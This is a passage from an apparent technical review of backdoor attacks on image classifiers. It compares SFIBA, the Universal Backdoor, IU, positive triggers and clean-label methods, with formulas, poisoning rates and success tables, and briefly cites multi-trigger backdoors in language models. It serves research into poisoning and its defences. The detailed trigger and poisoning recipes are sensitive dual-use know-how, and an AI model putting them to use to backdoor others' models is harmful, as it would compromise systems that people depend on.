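ImageNet-1K would need at least 1,000 places, one for each class. On 256-pixel images, blocks seven pixels wide provide only 972, so the blocks would have to shrink to six pixels, half the width that Yin and colleagues used at this image size. They tested smaller blocks in single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that a width of four pixels was enough. But a block four pixels wide covers 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas a block six pixels wide covers only 0.05% of a 256-pixel image, so it is unclear whether the CIFAR-10 result would carry over.

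Tiny-ImageNet also has too few places for its classes. It has 200 classes, but blocks four pixels wide give only 192 places in its 64-pixel images. An attacker could fit 1,323 places in a 256-pixel image by removing the gaps between 12-pixel blocks, but then a shift of a few pixels would make neighbouring triggers overlap. Using two shapes in every block would double the original 300 places to 600, which is still too few for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K.

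### SFIBA's results and the comparison with One-to-N

Yin and colleagues tested SFIBA with data augmentation on two networks per dataset. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a ResNet-family network and the second is for a VGG19. ASR is the mean percentage over all classes, and accuracy loss is in percentage points.

| Dataset | SFIBA's poisoning rate | SFIBA: ASR | SFIBA: accuracy loss | One-to-N: ASR | One-to-N: accuracy loss |
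|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 99.7 / 99.5 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 60.8 / 58.4 | 3.4 / 2.6 |
| GTSRB | 3% | 99.8 / 99.9 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 14.0 / 15.2 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
| ImageNet100 | 2.5% | 99.2 / 99.3 | 1.5 / 0.7 | 11.6 / 10.1 | 6.1 / 6.5 |

These are very good results for an attacker who uses no model, and on CIFAR-10 even the weakest class reached 99.0%. They undermine the claim that an attacker needs control of training, at least for datasets of up to 100 classes. SFIBA does need a fair number of altered images, 150 per class on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet100, compared with two per class in Lin and colleagues' smallest attack. The ImageNet100 victims also started from pretrained networks, so the results don't show what happens when a victim trains a large model from scratch.

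One-to-N's decline looks like the interference that Yin and colleagues describe. With four targets, it reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10 in Hou and colleagues' version, but in Yin and colleagues' tests it averaged 60.8% over ten classes and 14.0% over 43. Both averages are equivalent to about six classes that always succeed, so another possible explanation is that a network can distinguish only a few strengths of one patch. But Yin and colleagues ran each rival in what they considered its best configuration, and they don't specify how many target classes they gave One-to-N. If they gave it only a few, the remaining classes would have lowered the average without any interference.

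The comparison with the Universal Backdoor of Schneider and colleagues is less informative, because Yin and colleagues report its results only without data augmentation. In five of the six tests, it beat SFIBA or came within about half a percentage point of it. In the sixth, on a CIFAR-10 network, it reached 94.5% and SFIBA reached 99.8%.

### The proof that a moved trigger stops working

Yin and colleagues support their design with Lemma 1. According to the lemma, if an attacker trains a backdoor with an invisible trigger in one region and later puts the trigger in a region that doesn't overlap the first, the model will not choose the target class.

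The proof replaces the neural network with kernel regression, a much simpler model in which every training example votes on a new image and similar examples have more weight. Let $x_i$ be the clean training images, $A_t$ those that belong to the target class $t$, and $x'_j$ the poisoned images. The model's score for class $t$ is

$$\phi_t(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A_t} K(x, x_i) + \sum_j K(x, x'_j)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i) + \sum_j K(x, x'_j)}, \qquad K(x,z) = e^{-2\gamma \|x-z\|^2}$$

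where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that controls how quickly a vote loses weight with distance. The model assigns $x$ to class $t$ if the score is above one half. Now take a clean image that scores below one half and add the trigger in the new region. The poisoned training images contain nothing unusual there, and an invisible trigger hardly changes the distance between the new image and any training example. The votes therefore stay almost the same, and so does the classification.

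But this reasoning seems to apply just as well to the original region. An invisible trigger hardly changes distances there either, so the backdoor should not work in the first place. To get a working backdoor, the proof assumes that, within the original region, a triggered image is much closer to other triggered images than to clean ones. That can only be true if the trigger changes those distances substantially, yet elsewhere the proof assumes that the same trigger has a negligible effect. It also assumes equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, whereas SFIBA poisons at most 3% of the data.

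Even if the lemma holds, it would show only that the new position is unused. The attack also needs the network to learn a different class there, and then another in each further block. Yin and colleagues argue that if the moved trigger doesn't activate the neurons that serve the backdoor for class $a$, the network can learn to connect it to class $b$. This is plausible, but the lemma can't support it, because the lemma concerns kernel regression, which has no neurons.

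A backdoor's sensitivity to position can also vary. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that the attack became much more robust to changes in position if they randomly transformed the poisoned images before training. A victim who uses data augmentation unknowingly does much the same. The network then learns to respond to each trigger over a range of positions, and the attacker needs this range to stay smaller than the gaps between the blocks. SFIBA's results with augmentation suggest that it did in these experiments.

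### Position compared with trigger strength

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a method to find out what each contributes, gives more direct evidence. Yin and colleagues ran one on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-type network. They appear to have removed the parts cumulatively, and after each removal they reset the trigger's strength by hand to keep image quality about the same, with a PSNR between 40.3 and 40.9 decibels.

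| Version of SFIBA | Weakest class | Strongest class | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Without adjusting the strength for each image | 99.2% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Also without different shapes | 97.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Also without singular value fusion | 97.0% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Also without the wavelet step | 21.2% | 48.2% | 35.3% |

Removing the shapes lowered the mean ASR by only 1.3 points, and no class lost more than 2.2, though Yin and colleagues call the loss significant and conclude that the shapes are very important. The ASR collapsed when they removed the wavelet step. Without that step, they had to add the trigger directly to the strengths of the waves and make it much weaker to keep the images looking normal. In another test they left out the Fourier transform, again without letting the images look worse, and the mean ASR dropped to 10.1%, about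 the chance level for ten classes.

None of these changes affected the blocks, the channels or the gaps, so every class still had its own place when the mean ASR was 35.3%. Separate places are therefore not enough for an every-class attack. The trigger also has to be strong enough for the network to learn it from the available examples. M-to-N also failed without its recovery network, apparently because its triggers had become too weak to learn.

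The ablation does not show why the weak triggers failed. A trigger of that strength may be too faint to learn even alone, or the network may be able to learn one such trigger but confuse ten of them with each other. A single-target attack with the weakened trigger would have distinguished these explanations, but Yin and colleagues used single-target tests only to choose a suitable block size.

They also never removed the separation while keeping everything else the same, which would have been the most direct test of their view. The nearest experiment put two triggers for different classes into the same block and channel, one with horizontal detail and one with vertical. The triggers had ASRs of 90.8% and 89.2%. Sharing a place therefore seems to have lowered ASR by about nine points relative to SFIBA's usual results, which is some support for separation. But the network still distinguished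 the two triggers most of the time, even though it couldn't use position or colour to do so. The drop might be much greater with ten triggers in one block.

### Triggers that share the same pixels

Other attacks overlap their triggers even more. M-to-N spreads every hidden picture over the whole image, and the network still distinguished five of them almost perfectly. Salem and colleagues also stopped requiring separate regions when they moved from random patches to c-BaN's class-specific patterns. Any class could then use any permitted position, and the ASR stayed close to 100%. On CIFAR-10 this worked with four, eight and 16 shared positions. When they allowed the patch to appear anywhere in the image, both the ASR and the accuracy on ordinary images dropped significantly. A network can evidently recognise a class by pattern alone, but limiting the number of places where the pattern appears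 helps.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, studied interference between triggers that several attackers might plant in the same dataset. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with ten kinds of trigger at once, each in its own share of the altered images. At a total poisoning rate of 10%, or 500 images per trigger, the triggers largely coexisted with high success rates. At 0.2%, or ten images per trigger, the success rates varied, and the researchers found that some triggers could overwrite others at very low poisoning rates. Interference may therefore depend on the number of examples of each trigger as well as on how similar the triggers are.

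Li, He and colleagues illustrate the coexistence of ten triggers with all-to-one and all-to-all labels, which is weaker evidence about every-class attacks than it seems. Under either scheme, all ten triggers have the same effect on a given image, so the network doesn't need to distinguish them. An every-class attack fails if the network doesn't distinguish its triggers.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that triggers did not interfere with each other in language models. Models trained with three trigger phrases, each at a poisoning rate of 3%, responded to them about as reliably as models trained with a single phrase. The paper proposes that the triggers occupy distinct regions of the model's internal representation. This kind of separation is more general than SFIBA's, because two triggers could use the same pixels and still have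 very different internal representations. However, the paper infers this explanation from the success rates, and three triggers are far fewer than an every-class attack usually needs.

The attack of Lin and colleagues is the strongest counterexample to the need for physical separation. Their noise patterns all cover the entire image, yet the attack worked well with eight altered images per class, about a quarter of what SFIBA used on a dataset with a tenth as many classes. Their generator also links similar classes in a graph and passes information between them, so that the triggers for these classes push the network's internal representation in similar directions. If interference between similar triggers were the main obstacle, this should have made the attack worse. However, Lin and colleagues could use a surrogate model to check that each pattern still led to its own class. An attacker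 without any model can't do this, so separate blocks remain a practical way for them to keep triggers distinct, as long as the image has room.

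## The view that triggers should share features across classes

Yin and colleagues treat similarity between triggers as a danger, but Schneider and colleagues think an attacker should seek it, at least for classes that resemble each other. If the triggers for a cat and a wolf overlap, a network that learns the wolf's trigger has already learned part of the cat's. The altered images for one class then help the network learn the triggers for others, which matters a great deal when an attacker can alter only two images per class.

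They call this effect inter-class poison transferability. Take two sets of classes, $A$ and $B$, with no class in common. Poison transfers from one to the other if a rise in average attack success on $A$ brings a rise on $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{ASR}_a \uparrow \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\text{ASR}_b \uparrow$$

The definition covers any such rise, whatever its cause. To produce one, Schneider and colleagues' attack, the Universal Backdoor, builds every trigger from the same small set of parts and chooses which parts to use based on the features of the target class.

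### From class features to a pattern of squares

The attacker begins with a surrogate model. For ImageNet-1K, Schneider and colleagues used a public ResNet-18. They ran 25 images of each class through it and recorded the output of its second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that the last layer turns into a class prediction. Similar images tend to produce similar lists.

The list is too long to fit into a trigger, so the next step compresses it by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical method from 1936. LDA looks for directions in which the classes lie far apart while images of the same class stay close together. If $S_B$ measures the spread of the class averages and $S_W$ the spread within classes, the first direction is the vector $w$ that maximises

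$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

and each later direction does the same with the variation that remains. Schneider and colleagues kept 30 directions, so that 30 numbers describe each image.

They then averaged these numbers over the images of each class. Write $m_y$ for the average of class $y$ and $c$ for the centre, which is the average of all the class averages. The class gets a code of 30 bits, one for each feature $i$, according to the side of the centre on which its average lies:

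$$b_{y,i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_{y,i} > c_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trigger shows this code. The patch version is a grid of 30 black or white squares, each eight pixels wide, in the top left corner, and it covers 3.8% of the image. The blended version divides the whole image into 30 rectangles and tints each with one of two colours at 20% strength. The attack is dirty-label. It picks random images from any class and assigns the same number to each target class.

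### An example with four classes

Suppose a classifier has four classes and the attacker keeps three features, the most that LDA can provide for four classes. The averages in this table are invented.

| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Wolf | 5 | 4 | 1 | 110 |
| Boat | 1 | 5 | 2 | 010 |
| Lorry | 0 | 1 | 7 | 001 |
| Centre | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

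The first feature might respond to fur, the second to open landscape and the third to wheels, though real features are seldom this easy to name. If white stands for 1 and black for 0, the cat's trigger is white, black, black and the wolf's is white, white, black.

Suppose the training set contains ten altered images labelled as wolves and only one labelled as a cat. All eleven have a white first square and a black third square, so the network has many examples from which to learn what those two squares indicate. Only the second square separates cat from wolf, and the network can also learn about that square from altered images labelled as boats. With four unrelated patterns, the network would have learned nothing about the cat pattern from the ten wolf images.

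The codes may also let the network reuse features it must learn anyway to classify clean images. A white first square appears only with labels whose ordinary photographs also score high on the first feature, so the network can fit the altered images by letting the square raise that feature's value. Schneider and colleagues did not look inside the network to check this, but it would explain why they derive the codes from a surrogate instead of numbering the classes at random.

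The code also loses information. Wolf and boat differ in only one square, just as cat and wolf do, although the averages for wolf and boat are much further apart. A fifth class with an average close to the cat's, such as lynx, would probably also get the code 100. The two classes would then have the same trigger, and the network could assign a given image to only one of them.

The patch version of the Universal Backdoor partly keeps SFIBA's separation because each square has its own position, but the positions represent features instead of classes. SFIBA would need 1,000 positions for ImageNet-1K, whereas 30 squares can display more than a billion codes. Sharing features also provides more examples of each part of the trigger. With 2,000 altered images, a separate trigger for each class would appear in only two images. If each shared feature divides the classes roughly in half, each square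 is white in about 1,000 images and black in about 1,000.

### Results with 1,000 to 6,000 classes

On ImageNet-1K, the patch version had a mean ASR of 80.1% with two altered images per class (a poisoning rate of 0.16%), 95.5% with five (0.39%) and 95.7% with eight (0.62%). Random patches of the same size had an ASR of 0.1% at the lowest rate. The poisoned models classified 68.9% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 68.5% for a model trained on clean data, so the attack did not reduce accuracy.

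The success rate hardly rose between five and eight images per class, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to classes with identical codes. Classes with the same code share one trigger, and each triggered image can go to only one of them, so the mean success rate can't exceed the number of different codes divided by the number of classes. Their mean of 95.7% therefore requires at least 957 different codes for the 1,000 classes, which limits how common identical codes can be. Schneider and colleagues expect longer codes to remove the ceiling on the success rate but require altering more images.

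They also tried the attack on the largest 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset that ImageNet-1K comes from. They altered 12,000 images each time.

| Classes | Altered images per class | Poisoning rate | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.7% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.8% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.3% |

With 2,000 classes, the codes still had only 30 bits, but a mean of 99.7% implies that at least 1,995 of the codes were different. Code length alone therefore can't explain the ceiling on ImageNet-1K. The surrogate here was a CLIP model instead of a ResNet-18, and its features may have separated the classes better.

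The success rate in the last row is far above the roughly 0.02% expected from a model unaffected by the triggers. But it doesn't support Schneider and colleagues' expectation that larger datasets will need a smaller proportion of poisoned images. On ImageNet-1K, also with two altered images per class and nearly the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time. With 6,000 classes, the success rate was much lower, even though the network had six times as many altered images from which to learn the same 30 squares. The experiments also differed in the surrogate, the victim's architecture and the length of training, so the number of classes may not be the only reason. Sharing the same 30 features among many more classes probably contributed, because it left smaller differences between their codes.

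### One altered image in each of 100 classes

To measure transfer directly, Schneider and colleagues split the classes of ImageNet-1K into a group of 100 and a group of 900. They gave each of the 100 classes exactly one altered image with a patch trigger. They then trained models with increasing numbers of altered images spread evenly over the other 900 classes, and measured each model's attack success on the 100.

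When the other classes had few altered images, success on the 100 classes was negligible. It rose to over 70% as the other classes received more, although each of the 100 still had only one altered image. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a victim who wants to protect one important class has to protect the whole dataset. An attacker could place most of the altered images in classes that nobody checks carefully.

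In a second version they held the total at 4,600 altered images and concentrated them in fewer helper classes.

| Helper classes | Altered images per helper class | ASR on the 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 72.8% |
| 600 | 7.5 | 70.5% |
| 300 | 15 | 71.8% |
| 100 | 45 | 67.7% |

The number of helper classes made little difference. This is to be expected if the network learns the individual squares, because 100 different codes already include every square in both colours and in many combinations.

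A class's own altered images still matter. When Schneider and colleagues spread 5,000 altered images evenly over all 1,000 classes, the mean ASR was 95.5%. Here the total was similar, but the ASR was only 72.8% for the 100 classes that had one altered image each. If the network can recognize a code it has never seen from squares it learned in other classes, an attacker could target classes without poisoning them. The experiment can't show whether this works, since even those 100 classes each had an altered image.

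It also doesn't show whether the helper classes helped because their triggers used the same squares or because the squares matched features that the network was already learning. A good test would keep the black and white squares but shuffle the codes among the classes, so that a cat might get the lorry's code. Schneider and colleagues' random patches come close to this test. They had the same grid of 30 squares and showed no transfer, but their squares had random colours, which gave the network less to reuse from one class to the next.

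A different kind of backdoor provides a little evidence that relations between classes matter. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that group the classes and assign targets to the groups. Choosing the groups and targets carefully improved the attack success rate by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. These attacks don't let the attacker freely choose the target class for each image, so the result is only loosely relevant to the codes.

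### Fainter triggers from a graph of similar classes

A grid of black and white squares in the corner of a photograph is easy to see. Lin and colleagues still share features across classes, but they use a network to generate triggers that are meant to be both faint and effective. Their attack, IU, starts from the same kind of code as the Universal Backdoor, with 50 bits instead of 30.

They turn the codes into a graph, in which each class is a point and lines connect similar classes. Let $d_{ij}$ be the number of bits in which the codes of classes $i$ and $j$ differ. IU connects the two classes if $d_{ij}$ is below a threshold $t$, normally 5, and gives the connection the weight

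$$w_{ij} = 0.1^{\,d_{ij}/t}$$

Two classes are connected with weight 0.63 if their codes differ in one bit, and 0.16 if they differ in four. The generator is a graph convolutional network, which repeatedly mixes the numbers describing each class with those of its neighbours, in proportion to these weights. As a result, neighbouring classes get related noise patterns.

In training, the generator has to balance the penalty for visible noise against success on the surrogate. Let $x$ be an image, $T_y$ the pattern for class $y$, $p$ the threshold for PSNR, and $\ell$ the surrogate's loss when the label is $y$. The generator minimises

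$$(1-\beta)\,\max\big(0,\; p - \text{PSNR}(x+T_y,\,x)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\ell(x+T_y,\, y)$$

The first term is zero above the threshold, so making the noise fainter than $p$ requires has no further benefit. Lin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and trained the generator in less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

| Poisoning rate | Altered images per class | Universal Backdoor, patch | Universal Backdoor, blended | IU |
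|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 93.8% |

Lin and colleagues compare IU only with the blended version of the Universal Backdoor. This makes IU's advantage look very large at the lowest poisoning rate, where IU's success rate is 72.0% and the blended version's is 0.4%. They leave out the patch version, which had a higher success rate than IU at all three poisoning rates. IU's advance is that it achieves similar results with much less visible triggers.

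### How visible the triggers are

The blended version has a PSNR of about 19 decibels, or a typical change of 28 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. IU's triggers range from 26 to 34 decibels, depending on the threshold. At 30 decibels the typical change is eight levels, and at 34 it is five.

Neither paper reports the PSNR of the patch version, but it can be roughly estimated, because PSNR depends on the average squared change. Blending at 20% strength moves every pixel a fifth of the way towards a new colour, and a fifth squared is 4%. The patch moves pixels the whole way, but only in 3.8% of the image. If both versions use black and white, they should have almost the same PSNR, yet the patch has a far higher success rate with two images per class. A strong change in a small area is evidently easier for the network to learn than a weak change everywhere.

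PSNR also makes IU look somewhat better than other measures do. Lin and colleagues report two others, SSIM and LPIPS, which are supposed to agree better with human judgements of similarity. On both, IU's triggers at 26 and 28 decibels scored worse than the blended version at 19. IU scored better on all three measures only at 30 decibels and above.

Fainter triggers work less well. The table shows the ASR on ImageNet-1K at different PSNR thresholds, and what happened when Lin and colleagues changed the number of connections in the graph.

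| PSNR threshold | No connections ($t=0$) | Usual connections ($t=5$) | Many connections ($t=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 83.9% | 93.1% | 82.9% |
| 28 | 62.6% | 92.0% | 81.5% |
| 30 | 15.1% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 1.7% | 83.4% | 72.5% |
| 34 | 1.1% | 82.0% | 72.0% |

(The caption gives the poisoning rate as 0.062%, but this must be a slip for 0.62%, where the same 91.3% appears in another table. The abstract's 91.3% evidently comes from here too, although the main results have 93.8% at this rate.)

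With the usual connections, making the triggers fainter, from 26 to 34 decibels, lowered the attack success rate by 11 percentage points. An attacker who poisons eight images per class can therefore use quite faint triggers and still succeed four times in five.

### What the connections contribute

The column without connections is the best evidence so far for sharing. At 26 decibels the unconnected triggers worked 83.9% of the time, so sharing was useful but not essential. At 30 decibels, where the triggers were fainter, the unconnected ones almost never worked, while the connected ones worked nearly as well as before. Apparently a network can learn a thousand separate triggers from eight examples each if the triggers are strong enough, but faint triggers need to share features across related classes. This fits the Universal Backdoor's results, where the codes made the most difference at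 the lowest poisoning rates.

Another possible reading is that, without connections, the generator may simply have designed worse triggers, which would have failed even if the victim learned each class separately. Lin and colleagues' experiments with two other kinds of graph network are evidence against this. Those networks learn how strongly to connect the classes, and their triggers had ASRs of 27.1% and 0.08% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. According to Lin and colleagues, success on the surrogate did not carry over to models trained on the poisoned data, because nothing in the training had made the triggers correlate with each other. If that is right, a trigger can work on the surrogate and still be hard for a victim to learn from a few examples. The ASR of the unconnected triggers on the surrogate would help show which reading is correct.

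The column with many connections supports the opposite view. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 connected classes that have less in common, and the ASR fell by 10 to 14 points. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between triggers. In *FFCBA*, Yin and colleagues raise a related objection, that noise triggers in general look so alike that it is difficult to keep each one specific to its class. Both views therefore seem partly right. Overlap helps between classes that share features, but it begins to hurt when the generator extends it to classes that don't.

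Longer codes should reduce this problem, since fewer classes would share the same description. At 0.62% poisoning, IU's ASR rose from 83.8% with 40 bits to 92.7% with 50 and 95.3% with 60. Schneider and colleagues had expected longer codes to need more altered images, but IU improved without more of them. IU doesn't display the bits in the image, so the network has no extra squares to learn.

If classes help each other, an attack should benefit less on a dataset with few classes, and IU did badly on CIFAR-10. Its ASR there was 23.3%, 35.8% and 72.0% at the same three poisoning rates. Lin and colleagues attribute this to ten classes being too few for the triggers to reinforce each other. A rate of 0.16% on CIFAR-10 means eight altered images per class, and the same number per class was enough for an ASR of 93.8% on ImageNet-1K. The total was 80 altered images on CIFAR-10 and about 8,000 on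 ImageNet-1K, so the gap in ASR is roughly what the sharing view predicts. However, CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, and the same PSNR may leave less room for a recognisable pattern in 32 by 32 pixels than in 224 by 224.

### Triggers made from the target class's own features

The codes and the graph both make triggers share features with one another. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang and Wong (2025) instead make each trigger share features with the ordinary appearance of its target class. They sort triggers by their effect on a clean model. A positive trigger moves an image towards the target class, a negative one moves it away, and a neutral one does neither. A BadNets patch is neutral, since a checkerboard in the corner doesn't make a clean model mistake a dog for a cat. Huang and Wong argue that the usual neutral triggers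 make no use of what the network learns from clean images, and that positive ones should be easier to implant.

They first train a clean classifier $f$ on the dataset and freeze it. To make a trigger for an image and a target class $t$, they change the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the classifier's loss for that class:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{x_k}\ell(f(x_k),\,t)\big)$$

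Here $\alpha$ is the size of a step, and $\Pi$ keeps the change to every pixel within Marksman's limit of 0.05. The result depends on both the image and the target, so no two images carry exactly the same trigger. The attacker puts some of these images into the training set and later repeats the procedure on any image they want the victim's model to misclassify.

Huang and Wong assume that the attacker has the clean dataset and knows the architecture of the victim's classifier, which is more than a training-set-only attacker knows. Knowing the architecture turned out to matter little, since the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed between 87.3% and 98.6% when the frozen classifier and the victim had different architectures.

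The table compares positive triggers with a version of PatchMT, the attack that uses a separate patch for every class. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The dirty-label results at 10% come from a longer 2024 version of the paper by Huang, Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Patches, 1% poisoned | Positive triggers, 1% | Patches, 10% | Positive triggers, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
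| SVHN | 10 | 99.3% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 23.6% | 85.5% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.2% | 22.2% | 5.0% | 63.5% |

Positive triggers have no clear advantage over patches with ten classes, and did worse on SVHN, but they do better with 43 and 200 classes. They also had no advantage in a test with a single target class on CIFAR-10, where Huang, Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data and both positive triggers and a BadNets patch succeeded 99.9% of the time. A trigger doesn't need features of the target class when it is the only one the network has to learn, but those features help when the network has to learn many triggers from few examples of each. Positive triggers also reduced benign accuracy less on Tiny-ImageNet. With 10% of the data poisoned, it fell from 59.0% to 57.8% with positive triggers and to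 53.3% with patches.

But positive triggers are adversarial examples, so they can work without a backdoor. Huang, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing triggers made with four networks on a clean classifier and on one trained with 1% poisoned data. The clean classifier predicted the attacker's class between 40.9% and 75.5% of the time, and the poisoned one between 81.6% and 96.8%. Poisoning added 34 percentage points on average, so the backdoor is real, but much of the attack's success would have occurred without it. This makes the comparison with patches less informative about how networks learn triggers. The Universal Backdoor doesn't have this problem, because its squares had almost no effect in the transfer experiment until the network had trained on enough altered images.

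The same tests cast some doubt on an earlier result. Doan and colleagues suspected that Marksman's generator had learned something like adversarial examples, but Huang, Li and colleagues found that its triggers worked only 0.6% of the time on a clean model. When they used a trained Marksman generator to poison 10% of CIFAR-10, the attack's ASR was 37.5%, whereas Doan and colleagues had reported at least 99.1% in a similar experiment. Huang, Li and colleagues point out that a poisoned dataset, unlike Marksman's usual training, contains only one version of each picture. Doan and colleagues' experiment had that limitation too, so the gap may come from different poisoning rates or from details of the two implementations.

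Positive triggers also do much worse than the attacks that share features between classes. Their ASR was 22.2% with 1% of Tiny-ImageNet poisoned, or about five images per class. With five per class on ImageNet-1K, which has five times as many classes, the Universal Backdoor's patches reached 95.5% and IU 85.8%. The datasets and victim models differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A likely reason for the gap is that a positive trigger changes with every image. The network never trains on the same pattern twice and has to learn what the altered images of a class have in common, whereas the Universal Backdoor repeats the same squares thousands of times.

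Positive triggers can work without false labels, which neither the Universal Backdoor nor IU has demonstrated. In Huang and Wong's clean-label tests, at a poisoning rate of 10%, their ASR was 86.8% on SVHN and 92.2% on CIFAR-10. It was 39.8% on GTSRB and 24.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, where separate patches stayed below 1%.

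## The view that correct labels are the harder constraint

Huang and Wong's positive triggers can work with correct labels, but they work poorly when there are many classes. In *FFCBA*, Yin and colleagues treat correct labels as essential for an attack on every class. A dirty-label attack gives each target class images that plainly don't belong there, so if every class is a target, an inspector can find mislabeled images in any class.

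A low poisoning rate, such as two images in 1,280, makes such images hard to find by browsing. But an inspector can narrow the search with a classifier trained on trusted images, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). They gave 100 of 50,000 training images a BadNets trigger and the target label, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to compute the loss on each training image. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the altered ones, which had visibly wrong labels. A random sample of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average.

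An attacker who leaves the labels correct passes this check, but the network then has much less reason to learn the trigger.

### Why a network neglects a trigger on a correctly labelled image

Training changes a network most in response to the examples it gets wrong. The usual loss for a classifier is $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. If $z$ is the network's raw score for that label, the loss pushes the score up with a force of

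$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Suppose the network already classifies digits well. For a 7 with a bright pixel and the label 1, $p$ might be 0.01, so the force is 0.99. For a genuine 1 with the same pixel, $p$ might be 0.99, so the force is 0.01. The correctly labelled image therefore pushes the network to respond to the pixel with about a hundredth of the force.

Turner and colleagues tried the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 using only images that already belonged to the target class. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one target class. (The 25% must be a share of the target class, because one class makes up only 10% of CIFAR-10.)

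If natural features crowd out the trigger, the same trigger should work better when added to images that are hard to classify. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500 altered images. They trained a network on clean data and counted how often it forgot each image, meaning that it went from classifying the image correctly to getting it wrong. A patch trigger had an ASR of 37.2% when the altered images were chosen at random and 71.7% when they were the ones the network forgot most often. The ASR rose to 82.1% when the selection also took into account which wrong classes the network had chosen. The trigger, labels and number of images stayed the same, so the gain must come from the choice of images.

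The starting figure of 37.2% is less reliable, because clean-label patches work only some of the time. Wu and colleagues measured 20.5% for a clean-label patch in another experiment with the same number of images, and a different team measured 5.5% with five times as many. The design of the patch seems to matter, since black and white patterns did much better than patches of one colour.

Choosing hard images also helps less as the attacker needs more of them. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, or 1% of the dataset, so a clean-label attack on one class can poison at most 1% of the dataset. With 100 altered images, a fifth of the class, choosing hard ones raised the patch's ASR from 7.5% to 80.5%. With 250, the gain was much smaller, from 51.5% to 85.1%, because half the class can't consist of unusually hard images. Altering a fifth of every class would mean altering a fifth of the dataset.

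### Harder images and hidden triggers

Turner and colleagues made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker finds the lists for a picture of the target class and a picture of another class, mixes them, and generates a new picture from the mixture. The new picture still looks like the target class but has some features of the other one.

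The second method uses adversarial examples. Starting from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the small change that raises the loss of a separately trained classifier the most:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \ell(x', y)$$

Huang and Wong's positive triggers move images towards the target class, whereas Turner and colleagues move the training images away from it and then add an ordinary patch, so that the network has to rely on the patch. At test time the attacker needs only the patch. Turner and colleagues also put copies of the patch in all four corners, so that it would still work when the victim flips or crops the training images.

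In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, this attack had a success rate of 65.7% with 2,500 altered images (half of the target class), while a plain clean-label patch had 5.5%. With only 25 altered images, both had a success rate of 0.8%. The method also does not help a network tell triggers apart, so an attacker targeting every class would still need a suitable patch for each.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training set altogether. Let $t$ be an image of the target class and $\tilde{s}$ an image of another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on. Let $\phi$ stand for the features that a pretrained network computes from an image. The attacker looks for an altered image $z$ that solves

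$$\min_z \|\phi(z) - \phi(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

To a person, $z$ looks like $t$ and has the right label, but its features resemble those of the source image with the trigger. A network that learns to assign $z$ to the target class therefore tends to assign triggered source images to it too.

This works only if the victim keeps the features $\phi$. In the main experiments, the victim took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer. In one comparison on pairs of classes, such a victim classified 50.4% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 64.6% when the victim retrained three layers. The attack therefore assumes more about the victim than an attacker who controls only the training data can know.

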